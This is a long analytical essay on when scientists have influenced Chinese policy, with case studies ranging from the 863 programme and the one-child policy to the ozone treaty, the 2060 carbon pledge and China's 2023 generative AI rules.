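In *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008), the Chinese political scientist Wang Shaoguang distinguished six ways that issues reach the policy agenda, according to whether leaders, their advisers or ordinary citizens raised them and how far the public became involved. Advisers may write to leaders privately or publicise their views to win public support. One of Wang's examples is from 2003, when public anger over the death in custody of Sun Zhigang, a young migrant, led the government to abolish a system for detaining and expelling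 migrants from cities.

Wang concluded that private advice had become routine and that public pressure was growing more common. The cases show that each route exists, but not how often it works. The article also predates Xi, under whom limits on public debate have tightened. The campaign over delivery riders suggests that public pressure could still work in 2020, at least on an issue that fitted the Party's priorities. But police were detaining leaders of riders' strikes in the same period.

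*Policy Change and Expert Involvement in China* (2013), by Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University, compares several social-policy reforms to examine when experts succeed. It focuses on whether those who would lose from a change have a place in the decision-making system, and on how complex the relevant knowledge is. If those who would lose have a place in the system, they can block experts who approach the government directly, so experts do better to approach it indirectly. On technical subjects, experts face less competition from journalists and the public.

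Strict limits on frontier AI would score high on both. The losers would include leading companies and the ministries responsible for growth, all of which already have a say in AI rules. The subject is also highly technical. If Zhu is right, scientists should expect to change officials' understanding slowly, with few quick victories. This prediction is more useful than the general claim that experts matter, but it rests on a handful of social-policy cases, which can't establish that it holds for AI.

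Zhu earlier surveyed about 300 Chinese think tanks. Semi-official institutes seemed to owe their influence mainly to administrative links with government, and independent ones to their leaders' personal ties. Institutes have an incentive to overstate their influence in a survey, but the findings fit what is known about AI policy, where the same few well-placed people keep appearing.

### Did officials ever change their minds?

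The leadership controls nearly every channel through which scientists reach policymakers, which strengthens the objection that governments choose advisers who already agree with them. The best evidence against this objection would be a case in which officials published a plan, experts objected, and officials changed it.

The 2023 rules on generative AI come close. The CAC published a strict draft on 11 April and invited comments. In July, the CAC and six other agencies issued a much milder final version.

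| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | No clear exemption for research or internal business use | Only services open to the public in China |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that training data and output are true and accurate | Providers must take measures to improve accuracy |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent it | No three-month deadline |
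| Misbehaving users | Providers must suspend or end the service | Providers may warn users or restrict some functions |

These changes were substantive. A language model can't guarantee true answers, so the draft could have made most chatbots illegal. Chinese scholars and companies debated it intensely in the weeks after its release. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote that the CAC had "substantially revised" the rules in response to public feedback. The CAC plainly had not settled the details when it asked for comments, which is evidence against the view that all consultation is just for show.

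But companies and growth-minded ministries also wanted looser rules, as did many scholars, and the CAC did not explain whose comments prompted which change. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) describes the final text as an apparent compromise after hard bargaining between the CAC and other agencies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the CAC was less prominent in the final version. China's economy was also doing badly, with youth unemployment above 20% that June, and leaders wanted to reassure investors.

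The case is therefore good evidence that officials will revise a published draft and fair evidence that outside comment helped, but weak evidence that scientists in particular made the difference. It offers almost no evidence that scientists who fear losing control of AI had influence, because every change in the table made things easier for developers. Zhang Linghan, who later led one of the draft laws, welcomed the final rules, arguing that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity.

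It would be more persuasive if regulators had instead tightened a lax draft after scientists warned of a danger, against the wishes of the companies and the growth ministries. The delivery riders' clause is the nearest example, since it imposed costs on two big companies. No comparable case involving loss of control is known.

### Reach and traceability

The table ranks the channels by reach and by how easily an outsider can trace advice through them. Reach means how senior the audience is and how much action it can initiate. The rankings are judgements, and neighbouring places could easily be swapped.

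| Channel | Who controls entry | Reach (1 = greatest) | Traceability (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports and written instructions | The author's institution and leaders' offices | 1 | 8 |
| Politburo study sessions | The Party centre | 2 | 7 |
| Academy studies | Academy leaders and the bodies that commission them | 3 | 6 |
| Expert committees and drafting groups | Ministries and the CAC | 4 | 5 |
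| TC260 drafting | The CAC and member organisations | 5 | 1 |
| State laboratories | Government funders | 6 | 4 |
| Scholars' draft laws | Nobody, though officials choose what to read | 7 | 2 |
| Proposals by deputies and Conference members | The Party, through the choice of members | 8 | 3 |

Study sessions rank below internal reports, despite their more senior audience, because a written instruction on a report gives a particular official a task. TC260 would rank higher if the channels were ranked by practical effect on AI models, since every public chatbot has to deal with its standards. CnAISDA is not in the table because its members mostly reach Chinese officials through other channels.

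The channels that reach the most senior leaders are also the hardest to trace. The visible cases suggest that scientists influence tests and terminology but not leaders. That may be true, but the public record would look the same if Yao had persuaded Xi by letter.

Even a well-documented policy change would be hard to credit to one channel, because the leading advisers use several. Xue has chaired the science ministry's committee, advises the State Council and helped to build CnAISDA. Zhou directs a state laboratory and chairs the TC260 working group that may turn the laboratory's tests into standards. If one of those tests became compulsory, analysts could probably trace it to Zhou, but they might not be able to tell whether it resulted from his research, his committee post or a private conversation.

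## When have scientists changed China's domestic policy?

Older cases are a better test of what Chinese scientists can achieve. Historians can read the letter that four scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping in 1986, and Deng's reply, but outsiders cannot read what Andrew Yao may have written to Xi Jinping. In two of the four cases below, scientists with backgrounds in weapons research helped to start huge national programmes. In the third, engineers failed to stop a disastrous dam, and in the fourth, a scandal gave ethicists a chance to influence policy.

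### The 863 programme

All four scientists came from China's weapons and space programmes. Wang Daheng, who drafted the letter, had built optical instruments for tracking missile tests and adapted cameras to film China's first nuclear explosion. Wang Ganchang was a nuclear physicist, Chen Fangyun a specialist in radio electronics and Yang Jiachi an expert on controlling spacecraft. They were worried about the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan and new technology programmes in Europe and Japan. According to Liu (刘, 2019) in *863计划* ("The 863 programme"), they argued that China could not buy real high technology from abroad and might never catch up if it started late.

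The letter, dated 3 March 1986, bypassed the staff who normally decide what leaders see. According to Yin Chuanhong's 2023 profile of Wang Daheng, Wang's assistant Zhang Hong, who was also Deng's son-in-law, carried it through the "back door". Deng replied on 5 March that the decision must not wait, and by November the leadership had approved a programme named after the letter's year and month.

When planners asked Wang Ganchang how much money the work needed, he hesitantly suggested 200 million yuan a year. Xinmin Weekly (2019) contrasts this with the 10 billion the leadership granted, but that sum had to last about 15 years. It came to roughly 670 million a year, a little over three times what Wang had suggested.

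China's Ministry of Science and Technology, in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, credits the four scientists with the proposal and Deng with the "strategic vision" to approve it. Gewirtz (2019), in *The Futurists of Beijing*, shows that this account leaves out the premier, Zhao Ziyang. In the full text of his note, Deng told Zhao to take charge. Zhao fell from power in 1989 after opposing martial law, and later versions of the note omit his name. Even good scholarly histories, including Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), quoted the edited version.

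The omission matters because Zhao had been pursuing much the same goal for over two years. Inspired by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, he had told officials in October 1983 that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming, and had set up research groups to prepare for it. The scientists' letter used the same phrase.

In September 1984 Zhao had picked out information technology, bioengineering, new materials, new energy sources and marine engineering. In their letter, the scientists proposed seven fields, four of which were already on Zhao's list. The other three, space, lasers and automation, were close to the scientists' own specialities and are the clearest sign of their influence on the programme's content.

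Feigenbaum emphasizes the weapons scientists' role, arguing that they brought the methods and outlook of the bomb and missile projects into civilian technology. Gewirtz gives more weight to Zhao and to economic growth. The budget tends to support Gewirtz, since nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, both Zhao's priorities. The letter probably made the programme bigger and faster, but Zhao had already persuaded the leadership to aim for something like it.

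### Song Jian's population model

Three days after Deng's reply, Zhao asked Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to assemble a team to plan the programme. Song was a missile scientist who had become influential in civilian policy a few years earlier by applying the mathematics of control systems to China's population.

The government was already limiting births in the 1970s. Under its "later, longer, fewer" campaign, officials pressed couples to marry late, space out their children and stop at two in cities or three in the countryside. Fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that local officials already used heavy coercion, including pressure to have abortions.

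Deng's new leadership hoped to reach an output of $1,000 per person by 2000. An economy of $1.2 trillion would provide that for 1.2 billion people, but only $800 each for 1.5 billion. White (2016) reports in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* that leading scientists announced in 1979 that the population must stay within 1.2 billion, which would require most couples to have only one child.

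Song had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of control systems. He was also a protégé of Qian Xuesen, the father of China's missile programme, as UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) explains. The core of his model was ordinary demography. It starts with the number of people of each age, removes those expected to die that year, makes everyone else a year older and adds the births:

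births = β × Σ W(a) × h(a)

Here W(a) is the number of women aged *a*, h(a) is the share of a woman's lifetime births that occur at age *a*, and β is the number of children per woman. A computer repeats the calculation for each year of the next century. Song treated β the way an engineer treats a missile's steering, as something to adjust to hit a target.

Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned that the population could reach 4.26 billion by 2080. A rough calculation shows how it could grow that much. If women have three children each, every generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last. A century contains almost four generations, so the population grows about three and a half times. That would take China from nearly a billion people to nearly 3.5 billion, and the population would grow further because so many people were young.

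But that projection held fertility at three for a century, though it had halved in the previous ten years and was already below three. Starting from the actual figure of about 2.75 would have cut the growth factor by more than a quarter. Song's group also claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, an idea influenced by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 Club of Rome study that predicted disaster if growth continued. The equation also left out the reasons villagers wanted children. β was much harder to adjust than a missile's fins because many rural parents had no pension and depended on a son in old age.

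The projections impressed officials despite these weaknesses. According to Marketplace (2010), Song "wowed" key meetings with them. He had access to computers through the defence establishment, and few Chinese population specialists had comparable access.

### Did Song cause the one-child policy?

In *Just One Child*, a history based on two decades of research, the anthropologist Greenhalgh makes the strongest case that Song changed China's population policy. Her publisher's summary says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policy. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues more specifically that Song redefined the population problem, devised a one-child rule for nearly everyone and persuaded leaders that it was the only solution. She also thinks his science ended a political deadlock.

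Other scholars think the leaders were already moving toward a one-child rule. Whyte, Wang and Cai date the leaders' interest to 1978, before Song's projections, which they say supplied a "ready and purportedly scientific rationale". They say Chen Muhua, the vice-premier in charge of birth planning, played a critical role. According to a commentary in Taipei Times (2026), Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979 with the backing of Deng and another top leader, Chen Yun, but the leaders decided to implement it only after hearing the figure of 4.26 billion.

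In *China's Longest Campaign*, Tyrene White goes further and treats the one-child policy as the logical outcome of Mao's idea that the state should plan births as it planned steel production. Jacka (2007), in *Population Governance in the PRC*, objects that this oversimplifies the history, because party leaders argued about birth control for years and the strictest version of the policy was not inevitable. White does credit Song's group with some influence. In a 2016 chapter, she writes that scientists using faulty data persuaded Deng that the policy was absolutely necessary.

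Song probably affected how strict the policy was, and perhaps how soon it came, but he did not give the leaders the idea. This distinction makes the accounts easier to reconcile. Chinese cities were already pressing couples to stop at one child in the mid-1970s, so the policy would very likely have tightened without him. A nationwide one-child limit was much less certain, particularly in the countryside, where the leaders could realistically have allowed two well-spaced children instead.

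### The engineers who lost at Sanmenxia

Huang Wanli, a hydrologist at Tsinghua, is famous for a warning that proved correct. He had a doctorate from the University of Illinois, and his father was a senior figure in Chinese politics.

In 1954 Soviet engineers designed a high dam at Sanmenxia to trap the Yellow River's enormous load of silt and release clear water downstream. They admitted that silt would fill the reservoir within 25 to 30 years. Chinese planners replied that soil conservation upstream would halve the silt by 1967 and eliminate it within fifty years. *A Lamentation for the Yellow River* (Shang, 1998) reports that the Soviet experts thought a 20% reduction by 1967 and 50% within fifty years more realistic.

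Huang thought the whole plan was wrong because silt trapped behind the dam would cause trouble upstream. At a symposium of more than 70 experts in June 1957, he urged the designers to at least put gates at the base of the dam to flush out the silt. Wen Shanzhang, a young engineer, proposed a lower dam that would displace fewer than 150,000 people, compared with 900,000 under the official plan.

Shang found that twelve experts openly opposed the symposium's final proposal, though later accounts often present Huang as the only opponent. The twelve had little chance of stopping it, since construction had officially begun in April. Huang may have been the only person to say in 1957 that nobody should dam Sanmenxia at all, as Dai (1994) writes in *Never Dam the Three Gorges*.

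The symposium did accept Huang's advice about flushing silt, and the approved design included twelve outlets for it. But during construction, engineers under Zhang Guangdou followed a Soviet suggestion and filled the outlets with concrete. By 1967 workers had reopened every outlet, at a cost of 10 million yuan each.

The reservoir began storing water in 1960. By its third year it held about five billion tons of silt, which was spreading upstream towards Xi'an. Mao told Premier Zhou Enlai to blow up the dam if nothing else worked. Engineers instead rebuilt it twice and gave up most of its planned generating capacity. In 1978 its turbines had a capacity of 250 megawatts, compared with 1,160 in the original design.

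Haggart (2002) says the authorities sentenced Huang to hard labour after he spoke out against the dam, and contrasts this with the smooth career and million-yuan prize of an engineer who supported the leaders' large dams. But according to a Probe International obituary (2001), Huang's critics denounced him in 1957 for his opinions about Communist rule. His views on the dam may have worsened his punishment, but the case does not show that technical disagreement alone could ruin a scientist's career.

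The case also shows why experts' memories are poor evidence of what they once believed. South China Morning Post's *Hydrologist, 92, under fire for saying project was a mistake* describes Zhang Guangdou as one of the dam's main engineers and supporters. In 2003 Zhang called for an end to its operation and, according to Probe International (2003), said he had opposed the dam from the start.

Silt and repeated appeals from Shaanxi province, whose land was flooding, explain the government's reversal on the dam better than anything the experts said in 1957. The four tests could easily mislead here, because the critics spoke before the reversal and had a clear route to the planners, and the government eventually ran the dam much as Wen had proposed, accepting a large loss of electricity. A government may adopt advice because a warning has come true, even if the advisers persuaded no one.

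### The gene-editing scandal

The scandal that led to the national science ethics committee broke in November 2018. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 in embryos so that the twin girls born from them would resist HIV. Within about a day, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a public letter calling the experiment crazy.

China's health ministry had prohibited fertility clinics from genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction since 2003, but its standards carried no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court therefore had to convict He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally when it jailed him for three years in December 2019.

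In May 2019, the Chinese bioethicist Lei Ruipeng and three colleagues, including the veteran ethicist Qiu Renzong, responded to the scandal in *Nature* by calling for clearer rules with real penalties and a national register of such trials. Legislators put a general requirement on research with human genes and embryos into the 2020 Civil Code. In December 2020, they made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime in serious cases, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

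The detailed rules took much longer. The health commission published draft regulations on new biomedical techniques in February 2019, and the State Council's final version did not take effect until May 2026.

This sequence fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows well. Ethicists had proposals ready, and a scandal made leaders willing to act. But the ban itself is weak evidence of Chinese experts' influence, because many other countries already had one and foreign scientists were demanding action too. Leaders also had little to lose by imposing it, since no ministry or major company depended on producing gene-edited babies.

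### What separated success from failure

| Case | Did the experts' view come first? | Is there a traceable route? | Was the content distinctive? | Did the state accept a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 863 programme | Partly; Zhao had a similar aim from 1983 | Yes, a letter and a dated reply | Partly: space, lasers and automation | Yes, about 10 billion yuan |
| One-child policy | Not for the basic idea | Yes, meetings and projections | Partly: the case for a near-universal limit | Yes, though families bore most of it |
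| Sanmenxia | Yes | Yes | Yes, but builders blocked the outlets | Only after the silt arrived |
| Gene editing | Yes, on the need for stronger oversight | Partly | Weakly; other countries had similar bans | Very little |

A reputation earned in weapons work seems to have helped scientists influence policy. Song and the scientists who wrote the 1986 letter came from projects that had given China the bomb, missiles and satellites, so leaders had good reason to think they could deliver. Huang earned his excellent credentials in the United States, at a time when Chinese planners deferred to Soviet experts. Some Chinese hydrologists privately agreed with an American delegation that preferred another site, but according to Shang, none dared to say so openly.

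Direct access to leaders also mattered, most obviously when Deng Xiaoping's son-in-law delivered the letter to him. But at Sanmenxia, access only delayed the dam. Deng Zihui, the Party's head of rural work, personally argued to Mao for smaller reservoirs and got the project postponed. After a joint team of Soviet and Chinese experts endorsed the site in 1954, he could no longer hold it up.

A ready-made programme can speed up a decision, as the scientists' seven fields did in 1986. Wen also had one, with a specific water level and an estimated saving of 450 million yuan, but he lost the argument.

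Whether advice fit leaders' existing goals therefore looks like the most important factor. Deng and Zhao already wanted advanced technology and higher income per person, while the planners at Sanmenxia wanted a great dam. But these four cases can't separate the effect of fit from the influence of weapons scientists, because in both successes weapons scientists gave advice that leaders already favoured. A better test would be a case in which a weapons scientist argued against a project that leaders favoured, and arms control may provide one.

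Yao and others who fear losing control of AI have some of Song's advantages, including prestige in a technology that leaders value. But when they ask for slower development, their request is closer to Huang's than to Song's.

### Influence and good advice

Song's success did great harm. In 1983 alone, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them under pressure. White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, describes officials forcing women onto trucks and families killing baby girls because they wanted their only child to be a son. Rural anger grew so serious that in 1984 the government began letting many village couples have a second child if their first was a girl.

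The benefits were much smaller than the government claimed. Whyte, Wang and Cai calculate that at least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy started, and that fertility then fluctuated for most of the 1980s. They reject the official figure of 400 million prevented births, which rests on the assumption that birth rates would otherwise have declined very slowly. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970, rates fell much faster than that without compulsory limits. Wang Feng, one of the three, considers the policy China's worst mistake, according to ChinaFile's *‘China’s Worst Policy Mistake’?*

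Experts found it far harder to end the one-child policy than to start it. Chinese demographers warned with growing urgency about an ageing population and a shortage of girls, but leaders delayed major changes until 2014 and did not abandon the limit until 2016. By then the state had spent decades building a bureaucracy to enforce it, and had made local officials' careers depend partly on keeping births low.

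## What moved China on ozone and on climate?

Environmental treaties are a closer match for AI safety than dams or birth limits, because scientists asked China to give up something profitable to avert a global danger. China joined the treaty protecting the ozone layer in 1991. In 2020 it promised to reach carbon neutrality (no net carbon dioxide emissions) by 2060. Scientists contributed to both decisions. But foreign money and trade rules did more than scientists to bring China into the ozone treaty, and scientists' influence on the climate pledge can be traced to within one step of Xi Jinping, but not to Xi himself.

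### Two explanations of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that their stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

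Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

In 1985 British researchers reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit for the agreement to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials, who gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. Haas thinks they affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*,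 a chart based on his work, lists Molina and Rowland alongside Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and it is rather easy to show that the community influenced the negotiations if a negotiator counts as a member.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives more weight to the chemical industry. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, split from other companies by supporting international limits. Many observers suspected it of trying to create a market that its own substitutes would dominate. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them how fast CFCs could be phased out. Falkner is mostly explaining why the treaty became stricter after 1987, so he disagrees with Haas less than he first seems to.

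DuPont's research spending suggests how the two accounts fit together. The company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, when it first faced the threat of regulation. It revived the programme only in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone. The scientists' findings made regulation likely, which made substitutes worth developing, and the substitutes then made stricter rules affordable.

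Haas did his interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders thought. But he also argues that by influencing the United States and DuPont, the community changed the conditions under which other governments decided. Scientists could therefore affect China without meeting Chinese officials, by changing what the country could buy and sell.

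### Why China waited until 1991

*The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003) says that Chinese scientists played a major role in persuading leaders to take the ozone layer seriously, although it describes only one example. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion and China's possible contribution to it in 1984. By 1986, Song Jian, the missile scientist behind the population projections, headed the State Science and Technology Commission. The paper reports that Tang's research attracted national attention and prompted Song to send observers to a UN working group in Rome in May 1986, which was China's first involvement in the negotiations.

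Taking the problem seriously did not lead China to sign the treaty. None of the objections that Zhao and Ortolano report concerned the chemistry. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its CFC factories, most of which were new. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and that joining would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry had a reason to favor joining, because it supervised makers of household refrigerators who wanted to export, and the treaty banned its members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it.

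In 1987 the State Council told the national environment agency to coordinate an assessment of the costs and benefits. The ministries eventually agreed that China should not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help. China could hold out because it was the developing world's largest producer and user of ozone-depleting chemicals and could easily have made many more. If, to use invented figures, industrial countries had given up 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year while China and India added 80,000, the ozone layer would have gained very little. Industrial countries therefore had good reason to pay.

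Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in Helsinki in 1989, at the first meeting of the treaty's members. The London amendments of June 1990 created one, the Multilateral Fund, to cover the extra costs developing countries faced in switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries such as China and India joined. The same amendments replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out and gave developing countries until 2010 to finish it. China had refused to sign the original, less strict treaty, but it joined in June 1991 because other countries would now help pay for compliance.

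Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the driving force behind China's ratification. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, likewise attributes the treaty's success to the bargain between rich and developing countries over money and technology. Because of the trade ban and the Fund, China would probably have joined at about the same time without Tang. Her work got Chinese observers into the talks four years before the London meeting, which may have helped by giving officials time to work out what to ask for.

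### From signature to enforcement

China's first attempts to carry out the treaty went badly. It set voluntary targets for 1996, but produced 94% more ozone-depleting chemicals than planned and used 65% more. The economy was growing at about 12% a year, and products that needed CFCs, such as refrigerators and foam, were among the fastest-growing.

The environment agency was also partly to blame. It kept the work and the Fund's money in Beijing and left out the local bureaus that normally enforce its rules. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing from the Fund, and many did not know that either the Fund or the CFC rules existed. Most of the rules were circulars, the weakest kind of Chinese regulation, and generally carried no penalties.

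The agency began involving local bureaus in 1997 and using quotas and auctions in 1998. In the auctions, producers of halons, which are ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers, offered to close production lines at a set price per kilogram. The agency accepted the cheapest offers first until the year's money ran out. If one factory would close for 8 yuan per kilogram and another for 12, the same money would eliminate 50% more ozone-depleting output at the first. By 1999 halon production and use had fallen about 44% below their 1995–97 average, and CFC use was about 17% below its binding limit.

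That average included 1996, when output was nearly double the voluntary target, so missing the target had raised the baseline and made the binding limit easier to meet.

China reported that it had phased out CFCs by 2010. A few years later, atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, were falling more slowly than they should have been. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, looked for the source using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They used computer models of the winds to trace where polluted air had come from and estimate how much gas each region had released. They traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where the most likely cause was new, illegal production.

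NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the emissions before, during and after the episode. NOAA is the American agency that runs one of the two global networks monitoring the gas.

| Period | World (thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| From 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, explains how regulators missed the illegal use of CFC-11. The treaty's next phase was raising the price of legal substitutes just as stricter building standards raised demand for them. The foam industry had many small firms, and its suppliers hid CFC-11 in ready-mixed chemicals that inspectors had no equipment to test. In 2018 a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, bought samples and accused 18 Chinese companies of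 using CFC-11. China's delegation called the accusations baseless at a treaty meeting that July. By November it had admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak".

In a campaign from August to October 2018, inspectors checked 1,172 companies and found two illegal production sites, with a total of 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11. Eastern China had been releasing about 7,000 extra tonnes a year, so most of the illegal producers must have already stopped or escaped detection. Atmospheric measurements are much better evidence that the problem was largely solved, since they show that emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019. Emissions had begun to fall by 2018, and the campaign did not start until August, so the publicity may have led some producers to stop before any inspector arrived.

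China's leaders had accepted the treaty decades before this happened, and nothing suggests they wanted to break it. The scientists whose work changed enforcement were mostly abroad, using instruments that no Chinese ministry controlled. The environment ministry set up its own expert group on monitoring these chemicals in 2020.

### China's climate experts

In the late 1980s Chinese leaders saw climate change mainly as a matter for scientists and diplomats. According to *Chinese climate change policy 1988-2013*, they came to see it as a development issue over the next decade and made it a national priority by 2007. Chinese scientists had meanwhile been asking for a formal role. In June 2005 Ye Duzheng, Qin Dahe and other academicians wrote to the Party's Central Committee to propose a national expert committee on climate change. The government set one up in early 2007 (Baark 2023, *Shaping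 China's Climate Change Epistemic Community*). Most of the committee's members were meteorologists and atmospheric physicists.

Researchers' climate advice gradually became more about economics. Ding Yihui, a monsoon specialist, helped lead the UN climate panel's work on the physical science and, before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, assessed what the panel's findings meant for China. He Jiankun (not the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui), an energy engineer and vice-president of Tsinghua, thought researchers had spent enough time on why China should cut emissions and should now work out how. His laboratory modelled how different energy policies would affect the economy, which is more useful than a better monsoon forecast to a minister who already accepts that the climate is warming.

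Wübbeke (2010) argues in *The power of advice* that foreign research on China had underestimated such experts. According to a summary of the study in *Climate Change Awareness and Public Participation*, experts at semi-official institutes had significant influence on policy, and their relationships with officials were among their most important resources. Wübbeke left out campaign groups and foreign experts working in China, so the study cannot show whose advice had the most influence.

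Baark also includes Xie Zhenhua in the expert community, which defines that community too broadly. Xie ran the environment agency from 1993 to 2005 and then led China's climate negotiations for more than a decade. He acquired expertise, but counting him raises the same problem as counting Benedick, the American ozone negotiator. When assessing scientists' influence, Xie is better seen as the person who brought their work to the leadership.

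Even a prominent scholar had little influence before China's leaders were ready. In April 2009 the Tsinghua economist Hu Angang publicly urged China to promise emissions cuts at Copenhagen. According to *Nine key moments that changed China's mind about climate change* (Liu, 2021), a member of China's own delegation attacked the proposal, and the leaders did not adopt it. China instead offered to cut its carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output) by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Total emissions could still rise under this target. If an economy triples in size while its carbon intensity falls by 45%, its emissions grow by 65%.

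In 2014 China went further and promised that its emissions would peak around 2030. By then Zou Ji, deputy director of a government climate centre, had charted emissions per person against income for the major economies. Emissions in the rich countries had risen until incomes reached roughly $17,000 to $42,000 per person, then fallen. Zou thought China could peak at about $14,000. His comparison made a peak look like a normal stage of development that China could reach early, and much less like a sacrifice.

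Xie passed the chart to Zhang Gaoli, the Politburo Standing Committee member responsible for climate. Zou told Liu that the chart was "the very foundation" of China's promise to peak emissions. Zou is hardly a neutral judge, and the promise also came out of months of negotiation with the Obama administration, which wanted such a commitment.

### Where did the 2060 target come from?

Xi announced the goal of carbon neutrality before 2060 at the UN on 22 September 2020. Bloomberg's *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020) reports that most Chinese climate experts had no warning of it. The exceptions were at Tsinghua, where an institute under Xie had spent about eighteen months modelling ways to cut emissions. Xie had given HK$20 million of prize money to found the institute, and Energy Foundation China, which Zou headed by then, provided $2.5 million. He Jiankun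 led the project, according to Dialogue Earth's *Researchers unveil roadmap for a carbon neutral China by 2060*.

Liu gives the most detailed account of how the work reached the leadership:

1. In summer 2020 ministries were arguing over whether to drop emissions targets from the next five-year plan and concentrate on recovering from the pandemic. The environment ministry, which had little weight in the argument, brought Xie out of retirement as an adviser.
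2. Han Zheng, the vice-premier and Standing Committee member who now handled climate, approved the appointment. Xie told him about the research and gave him a summary.
3. Han called it "very important", told government departments to study it and asked for a more detailed report.
4. Some other members of the Standing Committee also discussed low-carbon development with Xie.

This account relies heavily on one anonymous climate advocate. Bloomberg reports only that the proposal "likely" reached Xi through Han. Neither article documents Xi discussing the target with Xie or He Jiankun. He Jiankun had advised the State Council since 2012, which Baark says let him deal directly with the leadership, but that does not show he had access to Xi. Xie told Bloomberg, "It seems our proposals had some impact."

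Ma Jun, who runs an environmental research group in Beijing, thinks Xie's main contribution was estimating the cost, which came to about 120 trillion yuan over 40 years, or 3 trillion a year. The yearly cost was about 3% of China's output in 2020 and would become a smaller share as the economy grew. A leader who accepts that a danger is real may still refuse to act if the cost seems unlimited, and this estimate made it look affordable.

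The 2060 date is harder to trace. Bloomberg says that Xie submitted recommendations for 2060. But Zou told Liu that Xi had surprised him by going further than the researchers, and Ma doubts that anyone in China had properly worked out how to reach neutrality by then. Tsinghua's plans became public only after the speech. One, which The Japan Times (2020) covered within a week, had a gradual transition until 2035 and a rapid one afterwards. Another had non-fossil sources supplying over 85% of energy by 2050, according to Carbon Brief's *Influential academics reveal how China can achieve its 'carbon neutrality' goal*. Any sensible researcher would have made a published plan fit the date once Xi had named it, so these plans cannot show what Xie recommended in private.

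### Smog, solar panels and diplomacy

Xi had other reasons to act. As leader of Zhejiang province from 2002 to 2007, he wrote 232 short newspaper articles. At least 22 of them dealt with the environment, but none mentioned climate change. He already thought pollution mattered, and something later convinced him that carbon emissions did too.

Smog probably helped push China to act on climate. In January 2013 the level of fine particles in parts of Beijing reached 933 micrograms per cubic metre, when the World Health Organization's long-term guideline was 10. Burning less coal reduces both smog and carbon dioxide, and Ma calls air pollution the strongest motive for China's early climate efforts. Smog is a less convincing explanation for the 2060 goal, because filters can remove most of the soot and sulphur from a coal plant's smoke while leaving the carbon dioxide. A government that cared only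 about smog could have fitted filters and kept burning coal.

By 2020 China also stood to gain commercially from carbon neutrality. Its factories made about 80% of the world's solar cells, and it installed just over half of the world's new renewable capacity that year. Setting a neutrality goal also helped China diplomatically. European leaders had pressed Xi for one only days before his speech, and it put him ahead of the United States. Liu attributes China's change of course on climate to Xi's determination, economic conditions and international pressure. The article doesn't list scientific advice as a reason, though it includes the Tsinghua research among its nine key moments.

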